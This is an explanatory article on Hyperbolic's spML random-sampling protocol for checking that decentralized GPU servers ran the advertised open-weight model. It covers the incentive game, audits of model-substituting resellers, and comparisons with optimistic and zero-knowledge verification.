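# spML: Hyperbolic's random-sampling check on decentralized AI inference

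## Why check that a remote server ran the right model?

spML is a protocol for checking that a stranger's computer ran the AI model a customer paid for. Hyperbolic, a San Francisco company that sells computing time on graphics processors (GPUs), published it in May 2024 as one application of a more general scheme, Proof of Sampling (PoSP). Under spML, a second machine repeats a random share of requests, and a server that gave a wrong answer pays a fine.

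Inference means running a trained model on an input to produce an output, such as a chatbot's reply to a question. It takes expensive GPUs and some expertise, so many users rent it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) notes that most users have no alternative for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B. Llama is an open-weight model, meaning that its developer, Meta, publishes the trained parameters, so anyone with enough hardware can download them and sell access. The customer sends a prompt over the internet and gets text back, but can't tell from that exchange what the server ran.

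In a decentralized network, customers also don't know who owns the server. Under the spML design in *Proof of Sampling* (Zhang and Wang, 2024), anyone may join, download the model and answer requests for a fee. The scheme requires open weights because a second server can repeat a computation only if it has the same model. Zhang and Wang argue that customers of a company like OpenAI can rely on its reputation, while an anonymous server has no reputation to lose.

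Jasper Zhang, who has a doctorate from UC Berkeley, and Yuchen Jin, who has one in computer science from the University of Washington, founded Hyperbolic in 2022, according to CoinDesk's *Math Olympian in Shadow of John Nash Tries to Solve Blockchain, AI* (2024). A month before spML appeared, Hyperbolic (2024) was advertising three services on a new website: running AI models for customers (inference), renting out GPUs, and paying the owners of idle ones. It planned to pool spare GPUs from personal computers and underused data centers around the world, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hyperbolic Labs raises $7M for its blockchain-based AI network* (2024). In July 2024 Hyperbolic called inference its "first product" and was still taking names for a test version of the GPU marketplace. Its suppliers have since changed, and by October 2026 the company was working with about 30 specialist GPU clouds,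 according to Nexithon Technologies' *Hyperbolic's $30M Bet That GPU Capacity Becomes a Traded Market* (2026).

### Lazy servers and tampering servers

A server can cheat to save money or to change what the customer reads. Zhang and Wang give an example of cheating to save money: a customer asks Llama2-70B to analyze a governance question, but the server runs Llama2-13B, which has less than a fifth of the parameters, and keeps the difference in running costs. A subtler way to save money is to compress the requested model, usually by quantization, which stores the parameters at lower numerical precision and so saves memory and often time.

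A tampering server may run the right model and then alter the answer, or it may add instructions to the prompt. Its reward comes from outside the transaction, for example from putting malicious code in a customer's program or recommending a vote that favors somebody's token. This matters for any scheme that relies on fines. A designer can estimate in advance the most a lazy server can gain, which is the cost of the computation it skips, but a tampering server's gain depends on what the customer does with the answer, which the designer usually cannot know.

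### Why the text rarely gives it away

A language model normally picks each word fragment at random from a probability distribution, so even an honest server gives different replies to the same prompt. An unexpected answer therefore doesn't prove that the server ran the wrong model. A smaller model substituted for the right one would also write fluently and answer many questions correctly.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a customer could detect a substituted model from its text alone. It did not measure how common cheating is. The researchers trained classifiers on 10,000 samples per model version to tell the output of four open-weight models from that of their 8-bit compressed versions. Accuracy stayed between about 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier had earlier reached about 98% in telling different models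 apart and about 80% for larger and smaller models in one series, so substituting a 13B model for a 70B one does leave a statistical trace, though a reader could not spot it in a single reply. Benchmarks did little better at detecting compression. Llama-3-70B scored 78.17% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, and its compressed version scored 77.84%. Asking the model its name fails too, because a server can add a hidden instruction telling it what to answer.

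Even with the randomness turned off, a customer may not be able to check a provider by running the same model at home and comparing replies. Cai and colleagues tried this with two small models and 100 prompts, and the replies from commercial services never exactly matched those from their local copies. They attributed this to differences in the providers' software and to nondeterminism in GPU arithmetic, meaning that the same model and input give slightly different numbers on different set-ups.

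### What audits of real services have found

Audits get around the problem by comparing many replies. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints (each a single model offered by a single provider) at nine companies selling Llama models. They collected about ten completions for each of 20 to 25 prompts, both from the service and from Meta's published weights, and counted how often two completions had the same character in the same position. If completions from the same source match each other noticeably more than they match those from the other source, the two sources differ and the endpoint fails. Eleven of the 31 endpoints failed, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

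A version of the test that compared word fragments caught a median of 77.4% of the known changes in simulations. The test could not identify what a provider had done. Compression, a hidden watermark and a wrongly implemented setting all cause a failure, and none of them is necessarily fraud. Still, only two of the nine companies disclosed any optimization that alters outputs, even though all nine were established firms with the kind of reputation that anonymous servers lack. The test is also easy to evade. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when a provider served a compressed model for only a fifth of requests.

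The 2026 audits mostly cover resellers of closed models such as GPT and Claude. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models at each of three popular "shadow APIs", which resell access without disclosing where it comes from. Their fingerprinting tool sends a fixed set of questions and finds the known model with the most similar answers. Eleven of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised, and two sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. On test servers running known models, the tool wrongly reported a substitution 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions, so chance errors alone are unlikely to explain eleven mismatches.

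The 45.83% figure is nonetheless an imperfect measure of lazy serving. Four of the eleven mismatches pointed to a larger or newer relative of the advertised model, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini, a substitution unlikely to save money. The largest drop in quality also occurred where the fingerprint was right. Endpoints sold as Gemini-2.5-flash matched that model at all three resellers, yet their accuracy on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. The audit could not establish what had changed. Zhang and colleagues say that a fingerprint match supports a claim of substitution but does not prove it.

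A November 2026 audit, *What the Middleman Delivers*, covers more sellers and newer models. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) bought access to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 through 20 relays, services that pass requests on to a model provider. They asked 25 questions per model, five times each, choosing questions that the genuine model answers correctly and cheaper models tend to miss. Seven of the ten relays that charged less than the official price gave significantly different results for at least one model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. With so few relays, the gap could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and the sample was not random. When the researchers repeated the test 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 relay–model pairs had changed from significantly different to not significantly different, or the reverse.

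Passing the test does not prove that a relay is honest either. Wu and colleagues mixed genuine GPT-6 Astra answers with answers from GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper related model. Their test flagged the mixture in 4% of simulations when a quarter of the answers were replaced, and in 77.7% when half were.

The same study is one of the few to look for tampering. It screened 3,332 replies to ordinary coding and set-up requests for planted packages, commands and web addresses, and confirmed none. If the replies were independent, the true rate would be below roughly one in 1,100. But a sensible attacker would wait for a valuable target, and Wu and colleagues cite earlier research that did find malicious edits in services that route requests for AI agents. The evidence for lazy or careless serving is much stronger than the evidence for tampering, partly because tampering can benefit an attacker even when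 it is rare.

Detection has improved quickly. *KBF* (2026), which compares what models can and cannot recall at the edge of their knowledge, caught all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no alarms on 16 honest controls. *API-TAIL* (2026) detects partial substitution much better than seemed possible in 2025. With 200 requests costing less than 16 cents in total, it detects a 10% share of substituted answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, with false alarm rates at or below 6.9% on 26 honest endpoints. It needs a local copy of the advertised model, so it works only on open-weight models. *AgentProv* (2026) reports that text-based tests can still wrongly flag an honest service because of the standing instructions providers add to prompts.

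These audits tested companies and resellers, not pools of strangers' GPUs. Their methods would only partly work for such a pool because they measure a service's behavior over many requests. In a network that assigns each request at random, 200 requests may reach 200 different machines. If the operators of a tenth of those machines always cheat, the results look the same to the customer as those from one provider that cheats a tenth of the time, and the customer can't tell which machines are responsible.

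### Deposits, proofs and the verifier's dilemma

Protocols for decentralized networks therefore try to check individual answers and attach money to the result. A few terms recur in them.

A **hash** is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from data. The same data always give the same hash, and changing even one character in practice changes the hash. A user can check whether two long answers are identical by comparing their hashes.

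A server must lock up a **deposit** before it can get work, which gives anonymous servers something to lose. **Slashing** means confiscating some or all of that deposit after the network finds that the server's answer was wrong.

A **Nash equilibrium** is a set of strategies in which no participant can gain by changing only their own. In a pure-strategy equilibrium, each participant sticks to one course of action. In a mixed-strategy equilibrium, some participants choose at random between several actions with fixed probabilities. If one of those actions is cheating, fraud continues at a steady rate.

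**Optimistic machine learning (opML)** accepts an answer unless someone disputes it within a set period. A validator who recomputes the answer and finds it wrong can submit a fraud proof, which costs the server its deposit and earns the validator a reward. This takes little extra computation when nobody objects, but it depends on at least one honest party checking the answers.

**Zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML)** requires the server to attach a cryptographic proof that the stated model produced the answer. Anyone can verify the proof without repeating the computation. The guarantee is mathematical and needs no assumptions about motives, but generating the proof takes a lot of computation.

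The weakness of opML is known as the verifier's dilemma. Checking costs money and pays only when it uncovers fraud. If servers are honest, validators lose money by checking, so they stop. Servers can then cheat safely, and once cheating is common, checking becomes profitable again. Hyperbolic (2024), the post that introduced spML, adds that a validator may skip the work, assuming others will do it.

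Zhang and Wang model the dilemma as a game between one server and one validator. Running the model costs *C*, the server's fee is *R*, the fine is *S*, and a validator who catches a fraud gains *R*<sub>C</sub> after costs. Each cell lists the validator's payoff first.

| | Server cheats | Server is honest |
|---|---|---|
| Validator checks | *R*<sub>C</sub>, −*S* | −*C*, *R* − *C* |
| Validator does not check | 0, *R* | 0, *R* − *C* |

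In every cell one of the two players would do better by switching, so no pure-strategy equilibrium exists. In the mixed equilibrium, each player randomizes so that the other is indifferent between its two options. The server cheats with probability *C*/(*R*<sub>C</sub> + *C*), and the validator checks with probability *C*/(*R* + *S*). Zhang and Wang assume a fee of 1.2*C*, a fine of 150*C* and a validator's gain of 100*C*. The server then cheats on one request in 101, the validator checks about one in 151, and 0.98% of all answers are undetected frauds. A customer who sends 50 requests a day would receive an undetected fraud about every two days.

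The values are illustrative, and the game's assumptions are unfavorable to opML, since a cheating server does no computation at all and a validator earns nothing unless it catches fraud. Still, the formulas show why larger fines are not enough. The server's probability of cheating does not depend on the fine *S*. Doubling *S* leaves the fraud rate at one in 101 and roughly halves the checking, because validators can check less often and still keep cheating no more profitable than honest work. A larger reward for catching fraud lowers the rate, but never to zero. spML instead uses a random draw to decide when a second server repeats the work, and pays that server for a correct answer whether or not it exposes fraud.

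## How does spML work, and why would a server stay honest?

Hyperbolic explains the idea behind spML with a train ticket. A ticket costs $10, conductors check one rider in ten, and a rider caught without a ticket pays a $100 fine. A fare dodger therefore pays an average of $10 a ride in fines, the same as the ticket price. Hyperbolic concludes that riders have no incentive to cheat, but on these numbers they have no financial incentive to buy a ticket either. Buying one is cheaper on average only if the expected fine is more than the fare, as it would be with a $101 fine. The theorem behind spML requires a strict inequality of this kind.

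The version Hyperbolic (2024) published alongside the protocol does meet that condition. A short bus ride in Zurich costs 2.80 Swiss francs, and the fine for a first offense is 102.80 francs. If inspectors check one passenger in ten, dodging the fare costs an average of 10.28 francs a ride. Even if they checked only 3% of passengers, dodging would still cost more on average than the ticket.

Checking an AI model's answer means running the model again, which takes about as much computation as producing the answer did. The protocol therefore has to give the server that checks the answer a reason to do the work, and the server that produced it a reason not to cheat.

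### A round of Proof of Sampling

Zhang and Wang define PoSP for any computation *f*(*x*) whose function and input are known across the network. In spML, *f* is the AI model and *x* is the prompt. The network picks a random server, called the asserter, to compute *f*(*x*) and submit the result. Usually nothing else happens, and the asserter collects a reward *R*<sub>A</sub>. But with probability *p*, the network also picks *n* validators at random, and each of them computes *f*(*x*) independently.

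If all the results match, the network accepts them, pays the asserter *R*<sub>A</sub> and splits a second reward, *R*<sub>V</sub>, equally among the validators. If any result differs, arbitration determines which results are correct. Each dishonest server then loses *S* from its deposit. An honest asserter still receives *R*<sub>A</sub>, and the honest validators share *R*<sub>V</sub>, so each earns more when another validator has cheated.

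Hyperbolic's posts from May 2024 add a commitment step and an orchestrator. Each server first submits a cryptographic commitment, which fixes its answer without revealing it. The orchestrator collects the commitments and decides whether to call validators. Hyperbolic (2024) describes the orchestrator as "a trustless random beacon", meaning a source of random numbers that participants can rely on without trusting whoever runs it, and suggests elsewhere that a blockchain could play this role.

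Researchers had studied fines and repeated computation long before PoSP. In *Incentivizing Outsourced Computation* (2013), Belenkiy, Chase and colleagues considered a central "boss" who hands out work to untrusted contractors, as in SETI@home, which used volunteers' computers. They noted that for many tasks, verifying an output takes as much work as computing it again, and looked for rewards and fines that would make honest work the contractors' best choice.

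Zhang and Wang's opML game follows more recent work on optimistic rollups, blockchain systems that treat batches of transactions the way opML treats answers. Akaki Mamageishvili and Edward Felten showed in *Incentive Schemes for (Optimistic) Rollup Validators* (2023) that the game between a malicious asserter and lazy validators has no pure-strategy equilibrium if one side's gain is the other's loss. Larger deposits and cheaper checking can make failure as unlikely as the designer wants but cannot rule it out.

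PoSP avoids this result partly by paying validators for routine work and partly by requiring them to submit the answer itself. *It Takes Two* (2024) proves that no scheme can have a pure-strategy equilibrium with everyone honest if verifiers report only "success" or "fail", honest work always passes, and checking costs something. Such a verifier can report "success" without checking. A PoSP validator can't do this because it can't normally guess a language model's full reply without running the model.

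### The eight steps of spML

spML has one validator, server B, and the user takes over most of the orchestrator's job. Zhang and Wang describe the protocol as follows.

1. The user signs a prompt and sends it to a randomly chosen server A. The user also pays a base fee *u*, which the protocol burns, or permanently destroys.
2. Server A sends back the output and its hash, with a signature.
3. With probability *p*, the protocol picks another server, B, at random. Otherwise A collects a reward *R* and the round ends.
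4. If the protocol has picked B, the user signs the same prompt and sends it to B.
5. Server B sends back its own output and hash, with a signature.
6. The user compares the two hashes. If they match, the user accepts the output and gets back a fraction *d* of the base fee, and A and B receive *R* each.
7. If the hashes differ, the user broadcasts both to the network. The servers broadcast the prompts they received.
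8. All the nodes (the computers in the network) vote on whether the user, A and B behaved honestly, and a verdict needs at least two-thirds of them. A dishonest server loses *S*, while the honest one receives *R*. An honest user receives the transaction fee and compensation of *u* + *S*/3, and a dishonest user loses a deposit *S*<sub>u</sub>.

Server A has to send a signed answer before anyone knows whether B will be involved, so it can't run the right model only when a check is coming. A also can't agree on a false answer with B in advance, because it doesn't know which server B will be. The signature prevents A from later denying what it sent.

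B's temptation is to free-ride. If B could see A's answer, it could copy it and collect *R* without running the model, which would make the check useless. Hyperbolic's *spML Breakdown* (2024) points out that both servers send their results separately to the user, so B never sees A's. This protection works only if the servers are independent. If one operator owns both, the servers can share an answer privately, and the theorem has to allow for that.

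The user could also cheat. An honest user receives compensation when a server loses its deposit, so a dishonest one might send A and B slightly different prompts, get two honest but different answers and claim fraud. Broadcasting the signed prompts exposes this trick. A user might also not bother to contact B, but the discount in step 6 gives them a reason to. Zhang and Wang conclude that honesty is always the user's best strategy. They reason that the network can never slash an honest node, which is true only if the vote reaches the right verdict.

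Zhang and Wang say that the voters usually only need to compare hashes. Two different hashes show that at least one server gave a wrong answer, but not which one, so somebody has to run the model again to settle the dispute. They acknowledge that this arbitration may be expensive but argue that it will never happen if every node is rational.

According to Zhang and Wang, users don't have to wait for a check to finish, because the incentives already make A's answer trustworthy. spML therefore works mainly as a deterrent. Most bad answers would reach the user unchecked, and the protocol relies on server operators deciding that producing them isn't worth the risk.

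### Getting two honest servers to agree

Comparing hashes works only if two honest servers produce exactly the same output. The audits of commercial services showed that this doesn't happen by default. Zhang and Wang therefore require both servers to use the same random seed, the starting number from which a computer generates its "random" choices. With the same seed and the same probabilities, A and B pick the same word fragments.

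The probabilities also have to be identical, which is harder. GPUs normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. A tiny difference can occasionally change which word is chosen, and the rest of the reply then diverges. Zhang and Wang propose fixed-point arithmetic, which keeps a set number of digits after the point, or software libraries that perform floating-point operations the same way on every machine.

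Server B needs a copy of the open model and all the context for a request, including earlier messages in the conversation. The user has to send this context with each request, so server B can answer even if it didn't handle the earlier messages. Prompts and outputs travel directly between users and servers, while the blockchain handles only periodic balances and disputes.

### The assumptions and the theorem

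The proof that honesty pays rests on three assumptions.

1. If a validator is not colluding with the asserter, their answers match only when both are honest.
2. Every server would rather do the work and receive its reward than lose its deposit. In symbols, *R*<sub>A</sub> − *C* > −*S* and *R*<sub>V</sub>/*n* − *C* > −*S*, where *C* is the cost of running the model once.
3. The asserter controls a fraction *r* of the nodes, and no larger group can collude.

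Under the first two assumptions, honesty is a dominant strategy for an independent validator, meaning that it is the better choice no matter what the other players do. If the validator cheats, its answer won't match the asserter's, and it will lose *S* in arbitration. If it is honest, it earns at least *R*<sub>V</sub>/*n* − *C*, whatever the asserter has done.

The asserter's decision is more complicated because some of the validators may be its accomplices. If it answers honestly, it earns *R*<sub>A</sub> − *C*, and any accomplices picked as validators can copy its answer and collect their share of the reward for free. If it cheats, there are three possible outcomes:

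- There is no check, and the asserter gains up to *U*<sub>1</sub>.
- There is a check, but every validator is an accomplice. This happens with probability *r*<sup>*n*</sup> once a check begins, and the group gains up to *U*<sub>2</sub>.
- There is a check, and at least one validator is independent. The asserter loses *S*. Any accomplices among the validators now do better by computing the correct answer and exposing the fraud, because supporting the asserter would cost them their own deposits.

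Zhang and Wang's Theorem 1 compares the average payoff from honesty with the average payoff from cheating. It states that honesty is the asserter's dominant strategy if and only if

*R*<sub>A</sub> + *pS* − (1 − *p*)*U*<sub>1</sub> − *C* + (1 − *r*<sup>*n*</sup> − (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>)*pC* > *pr*<sup>*n*</sup>(*U*<sub>2</sub> + *S* − *R*<sub>V</sub>).

The long bracket on the left is the probability that the validators include at least one accomplice and at least one independent server. In that case the cheating group has to run the model, at a cost of *C*, so that its accomplices can submit the right answer.

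The published proof contains a small error. Its formula for the cheater's payoff subtracts *C* even when none of the validators is an accomplice, although nobody in the group would then need to run the model. Taken literally, the proof gives a slightly weaker condition than the theorem. The theorem's condition fits the reasoning and is also more cautious.

### Deriving the sampling rate

spML uses one validator, so *n* = 1. Zhang and Wang also set both rewards equal to *R*. A lazy server that skips the computation and escapes a check keeps its whole reward, so *U*<sub>1</sub> = *R*. If B is an accomplice, the pair collects two rewards without running the model, so *U*<sub>2</sub> = 2*R*. The theorem then becomes

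*R* + *pS* − (1 − *p*)*R* − *C* + (1 − *r* − (1 − *r*))*pC* > *pr*(2*R* + *S* − *R*).

The long bracket is now zero, because a single validator is either an accomplice or not. On the left, *R* − (1 − *p*)*R* simplifies to *pR*. On the right, 2*R* − *R* is *R*. That leaves

*pR* + *pS* − *C* > *pr*(*R* + *S*).

Moving *C* to the right and the other term to the left gives

*p*(*R* + *S*) − *pr*(*R* + *S*) > *C*,

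which is the same as

*p*(1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*) > *C*.

Dividing by (1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*) gives the minimum sampling rate:

*p* > *C* / ((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)).

The payoffs behind the algebra fit in a small table, which counts the earnings of A and any accomplice together.

| After server A answers | Probability | Payoff if A is honest | Payoff if A cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 1 − *p* | *R* − *C* | *R* |
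| Independent server checks | *p*(1 − *r*) | *R* − *C* | −*S* |
| Accomplice checks | *pr* | 2*R* − *C* | 2*R* |

A always saves *C* by cheating, but with probability *p*(1 − *r*) it loses the reward *R* and the deposit *S*. The formula requires the average loss to exceed the saving, just as the average fine on the bus has to exceed the fare. *C* corresponds to the fare, and *R* + *S* to the fine.

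A server that runs a smaller model saves less than *C*, the amount it would save by skipping the work entirely, so a sampling rate that deters skipping also deters using a smaller model. But setting *U*<sub>1</sub> = *R* leaves out any payment from outside the transaction, so the formula doesn't cover a server that someone else pays to return false answers.

The protocol sets the sampling rate, so validators can't respond to a larger fine by checking less often, as they can in the opML game. Increasing *S* therefore makes cheating less attractive at any given rate, or allows the network to check fewer answers. With a fine of 150*C*, as in Zhang and Wang's opML example, the required rate is below 1% unless accomplices control about a third of the network or more.

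Accomplices raise the required checking rate because checks assigned to them are wasted. If they control half the nodes, the network has to check twice as often as it would with none. Using more validators per check would help, but checking more requests with one validator each would expose a habitual cheater more often for the same computing time. For example, if accomplices control 10% of a large network, adding a second validator doubles the computing time but only raises the chance that at least one validator is independent from 90% to 99%.

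The formula compares honest work with cheating but leaves out whether a server would want to take part. If the reward *R* is below the inference cost *C*, a high enough fine can still make cheating worse than honesty, but an independent server may lose money either way and would do better to leave. To work, the network needs both a reward that covers the cost of inference and a fine that deters cheating.

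### The 2024 and 2025 versions

The derivation above comes from the May 2024 paper, whose abstract claims that PoSP "has a unique Nash Equilibrium in pure strategies". The abstract of the May 2025 revision omits "unique" and claims only "a pure strategy Nash Equilibrium". The revision also adds a new cryptographic protocol and four authors: Xiaoyuan Liu, Sijun Tan and Raluca Ada Popa of UC Berkeley, and Ciamac Moallemi of Columbia. Hyperbolic had already named all four as research collaborators in its May 2024 announcement.

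Dropping "unique" makes the claim much weaker. Everyone driving on the right is an equilibrium, but so is everyone driving on the left. Similarly, showing that honesty is an equilibrium does not rule out another one in which servers cheat and none of them would gain by becoming honest alone.

The 2024 paper excludes that possibility by assuming that a wrong answer never matches an independent server's answer. But spML requires servers to use identical arithmetic and random seeds, which makes such a match easy to imagine. If A and B both run Llama2-13B instead of Llama2-70B, even without coordinating, they will produce the same wrong output and the same hash. Both receive *R*, and neither would gain by being the only one to switch to the more expensive model.

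## What does the checking cost, and what does Hyperbolic say it runs?

Each spML check repeats one inference, so checking a share *p* of requests adds an average of *p* inferences per request. The formula for the minimum sampling rate, *p* > *C*/((1 − *r*)(*R* + *S*)), therefore also gives the minimum extra computation. In the table below, running the model once costs 1 and the reward is 1.2. These numbers are illustrative.

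| Fine (*S*) | Colluding share (*r*) | Sampling rate must exceed | Roughly one check per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 9.9% | 10 requests |
| 100 | 10% | 1.1% | 91 requests |
| 100 | 50% | 2.0% | 51 requests |
| 150 | 10% | 0.735% | 136 requests |

The last row is Zhang and Wang's example, calculated from an assumed fine, reward and colluding share. Their 2024 paper puts it under the heading "Empirical Evaluation" but reports no experiment or measurements of the protocol's costs.

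Raising the fine from 10 to 100 cuts the required checking rate by a factor of nine. Accomplices have less effect, since the rate does not quite double when their share of the network rises from 10% to 50%. A designer would therefore want a very large fine, but servers have to put up the money for it.

### Costs the formula leaves out

One inference may cost a fraction of a cent, but a server can give many wrong answers before the network settles the first dispute. Its deposit has to be roughly as large as the cost of all the work it could skip before the network stops it. Suppose a server skips the work on 10,000 requests before that first dispute is settled. The fine is 100 times the cost of one inference, 10% of servers collude, and the network checks 1.1% of answers. Independent servers then check about 99 of the skipped requests. Measured in inference costs, the server owes about 9,900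 in fines and forfeits 119 in rewards, slightly more than the 10,000 it saved. If its deposit is only 100, it loses 219 in total and comes out far ahead. Slow disputes therefore require large deposits, which tie up money and may keep out the small operators that a decentralized network hopes to attract.

Server B also has to be paid. At a sampling rate of 1.1% and a reward of 1.2, validators' pay adds about 0.013 to the cost of each request. Zhang and Wang don't say who pays this. The user's discount costs little by comparison, because checks are so rare that even a nearly full refund after each one would return only about 1% of the base fees a user pays over time.

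Deterministic arithmetic could add much more computing time than the checks, because it slows down every request and not only the sampled ones. At a sampling rate of 1.1%, a 1.1% slowdown would add as much computing time as all the checks. The slowdown could be far larger with software floating-point libraries, one of the two methods that Zhang and Wang propose, because they carry out in many steps what a GPU normally does in dedicated hardware. Random assignment also adds computing time in long conversations. Inference providers commonly keep intermediate results from earlier messages in memory, but a server that receives a conversation for the first time has to process all of it.

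Disputes could also require a lot of computation if honest servers sometimes disagree. In a network of 1,000 nodes where 1% of checks end in a mismatch because of rounding or faulty hardware, a sampling rate of 1.1% would lead to about one dispute in every 9,100 requests. If the two-thirds majority needed for a verdict all had to run the model, each dispute would take 667 inferences. Disputes would then add about 7% to the network's computation, more than six times as much as the checks themselves.

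Checking also reduces users' privacy. A checked prompt goes to a second stranger's machine, which adds little risk because users of such a network already send their prompts to randomly chosen strangers. A dispute is more serious because servers A and B broadcast the prompt to the whole network. Each request contains any earlier messages the model needs, so the broadcast can expose an entire conversation. A server willing to lose its deposit could force a broadcast by submitting a wrong answer to a check.

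### Compared with opML

opML schedules no checks, but in Zhang and Wang's examples the two systems do nearly the same amount of checking. The validator in their opML game checks with probability *C*/(*R* + *S*), or 0.66% with their values. With no accomplices, spML's minimum sampling rate is the same expression. In both systems, this is the rate at which a server earns as much by cheating as by working honestly.

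opML validators have no reason to check more often than that, so servers remain indifferent and some of them cheat. spML can set the rate slightly higher, which makes honesty strictly more profitable. On Zhang and Wang's numbers, it removes the 0.98% of answers that were undetected frauds by raising the checking rate from 0.66% to 0.735%, which also allows for a 10% colluding share. The advantage over opML comes from taking the decision to check away from validators, and it holds only as far as the theorem's assumptions do.

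The other difference is opML's waiting period. Hyperbolic argues that AI users can't realistically wait ten days for verification. Someone chatting with a model could still read the reply immediately, but the delay matters more when an answer triggers something irreversible, such as a payment by a blockchain program. The delay also gives anyone who suspects a wrong answer time to challenge it, whereas spML provides no later opportunity to challenge an answer that wasn't randomly selected for checking.

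### Compared with zero-knowledge proofs

When Hyperbolic published spML, zkML looked impractical for large models. Zhang and Wang cited about 16 minutes to generate a proof for a nanoGPT model with 1 million parameters. They expected days or weeks for Llama2-70B, which has 70,000 times as many parameters. If proof time grew in proportion to parameter count, the proof would have taken just over two years. They did not say how much text the 16-minute proof covered, so the figure can't be converted into a speed.

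That comparison is now out of date. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2, 2026) presents FlashProve, a prototype from researchers at the company and several partner institutions. It produces a zkSNARK, a compact zero-knowledge proof that a user can check without querying the server. According to Razzaq's *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (2026), the provider first publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint tied to one exact set of model weights. This takes about 39 minutes and covers about 16 million requests. A GPU then generates a proof for each request, showing that the committed weights produced the reply.

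The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model that uses about 17 billion of its 400 billion parameters for each token, or word fragment. A single Nvidia H100, a data-center GPU, generated proofs at about 110 tokens a second. According to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, proving took about 72 times as much GPU time as ordinary inference on average, and about 94 times as much at the heaviest load tested. The only earlier proof for the same model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster, leaving aside any difference in hardware.

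One proof covers a whole request, not just one token, but the request is limited to 1,024 tokens of context. Context normally includes the prompt and the reply, so the limit rules out long documents and most long conversations. spML has no such limit, because server B can repeat any request the model accepts.

The speed of 110 tokens a second also depends on handling many requests together. Razzaq says a batch of 24 takes nearly four minutes. A single request runs at about 17 tokens a second, so the full 1,024 tokens take about a minute. The user can read the reply without waiting for this, since the server generates the proof afterward. But each proof is an 18.78-megabyte download and takes about 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor. Someone who sends 50 full-length requests a day would download almost a gigabyte of proofs daily.

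A valid proof also doesn't show that the committed weights are those of the advertised model. The speed tests used a public version of Maverick compressed to 4 bits, and a provider could validly prove it had served such a version to a customer who expected the original. To detect this, the customer has to know which weights the commitment represents.

The next table compares the extra GPU time that checking takes, measured in ordinary inferences per 100 requests. It uses a fine of 100 and a reward of 1.2, as before, and covers only requests short enough for FlashProve.

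| Method | Extra GPU time per 100 requests |
|---|---|
| spML with a 10% colluding share, checking 1.1% of requests | 1.1 |
| FlashProve proofs for a random 0.99% of requests | 71–93 |
| Running every request a second time | 100 |
| FlashProve proofs for every request | 7,200–9,400 |

The second row is a hypothetical combination of the two ideas. FlashProve generates proofs after the reply, so a network could demand them at random and fine any server that failed to produce one. The network could check slightly fewer requests than spML does because no colluding server could confirm a false answer. However, it would have to pay for the proofs, because an honest server that paid for its own would lose 72 to 94 inferences' worth of GPU time at each check, almost as much as the fine for cheating.

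In its *AVS Spotlight* post about Hyperbolic, EigenCloud, the company behind the blockchain platform EigenLayer, describes PoSP as 100 to 1,000 times more cost-efficient than zkML. Based on the table's figures, FlashProve's checking costs about 6,500 to 8,600 times as much as spML's, but the ratio falls to between about 72 and 94 if the cost of producing the answers is included. Neither calculation includes spML's deposits, disputes or slower arithmetic.

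FlashProve takes much more computation than spML, but it gives the user evidence about each answer. At a sampling rate of 1.1%, spML leaves about 99% of answers unchecked and relies on fines to keep servers honest. An outside bribe can outweigh a fine, but it doesn't help a server prove a false answer. FlashProve also works for closed models, because the proof reveals nothing about the weights, and no second server has to see the prompt.

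FlashProve is still a prototype. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove the protocol's main security properties. Pogorelec notes that the team doesn't promise that the technical paper, the Lean version and the running code all match. Anthropic, as quoted by Constantin, calls the work "intermediate progress, and not a completed research agenda". Other groups are working on the same problem. *DeepProve*, by Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), is a system for verifying language-model inference from end to end.

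For a network of low-cost GPUs, re-running a small sample still takes far less compute than proving every answer. Zhang and Wang argued that zkML would need days or weeks per proof, but that is no longer true for short requests.

### What Hyperbolic says it runs

In an undated post about PoSP, Hyperbolic says it processes more than a billion tokens a day for over 40,000 developers. The system it describes differs in several ways from the open network in the paper.

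| | spML in the 2024 paper | Hyperbolic's description of its network |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers a request | A randomly chosen server | Third-party servers, assigned by computing requirements |
| Who checks it | Another randomly chosen server | "Trusted validator nodes" |
| Sampling rate | One predetermined rate | Varies with the server's reputation and deposit |
| Who handles a mismatch | The user broadcasts it and all nodes vote | The validator reports it through an orchestrator, which starts arbitration |

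Trusted validators remove some of the hardest problems in the design. If none of them colludes with a server, the colluding share *r* drops out of the formula, and a fine of 100 requires a sampling rate of just under 1%, however many servers an attacker controls. The validators also need no special incentive, since the network already trusts them to do the work. The checking wouldn't need many machines either. If the network produced a billion tokens a day, validators sampling at 1.1% would have to reproduce about 11 million of them.

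The paper's protocol was meant to work without trusted parties. The user compares the answers and so knows when a check has taken place. In the system that Hyperbolic describes, the validators and the orchestrator compare the answers, and customers have to trust that the checks happen. Hyperbolic doesn't say in the post who runs the validators or how it chose them. This arrangement can work well, but customers who trust Hyperbolic to check honestly are relying on a company's reputation, as customers of a centralized provider do.

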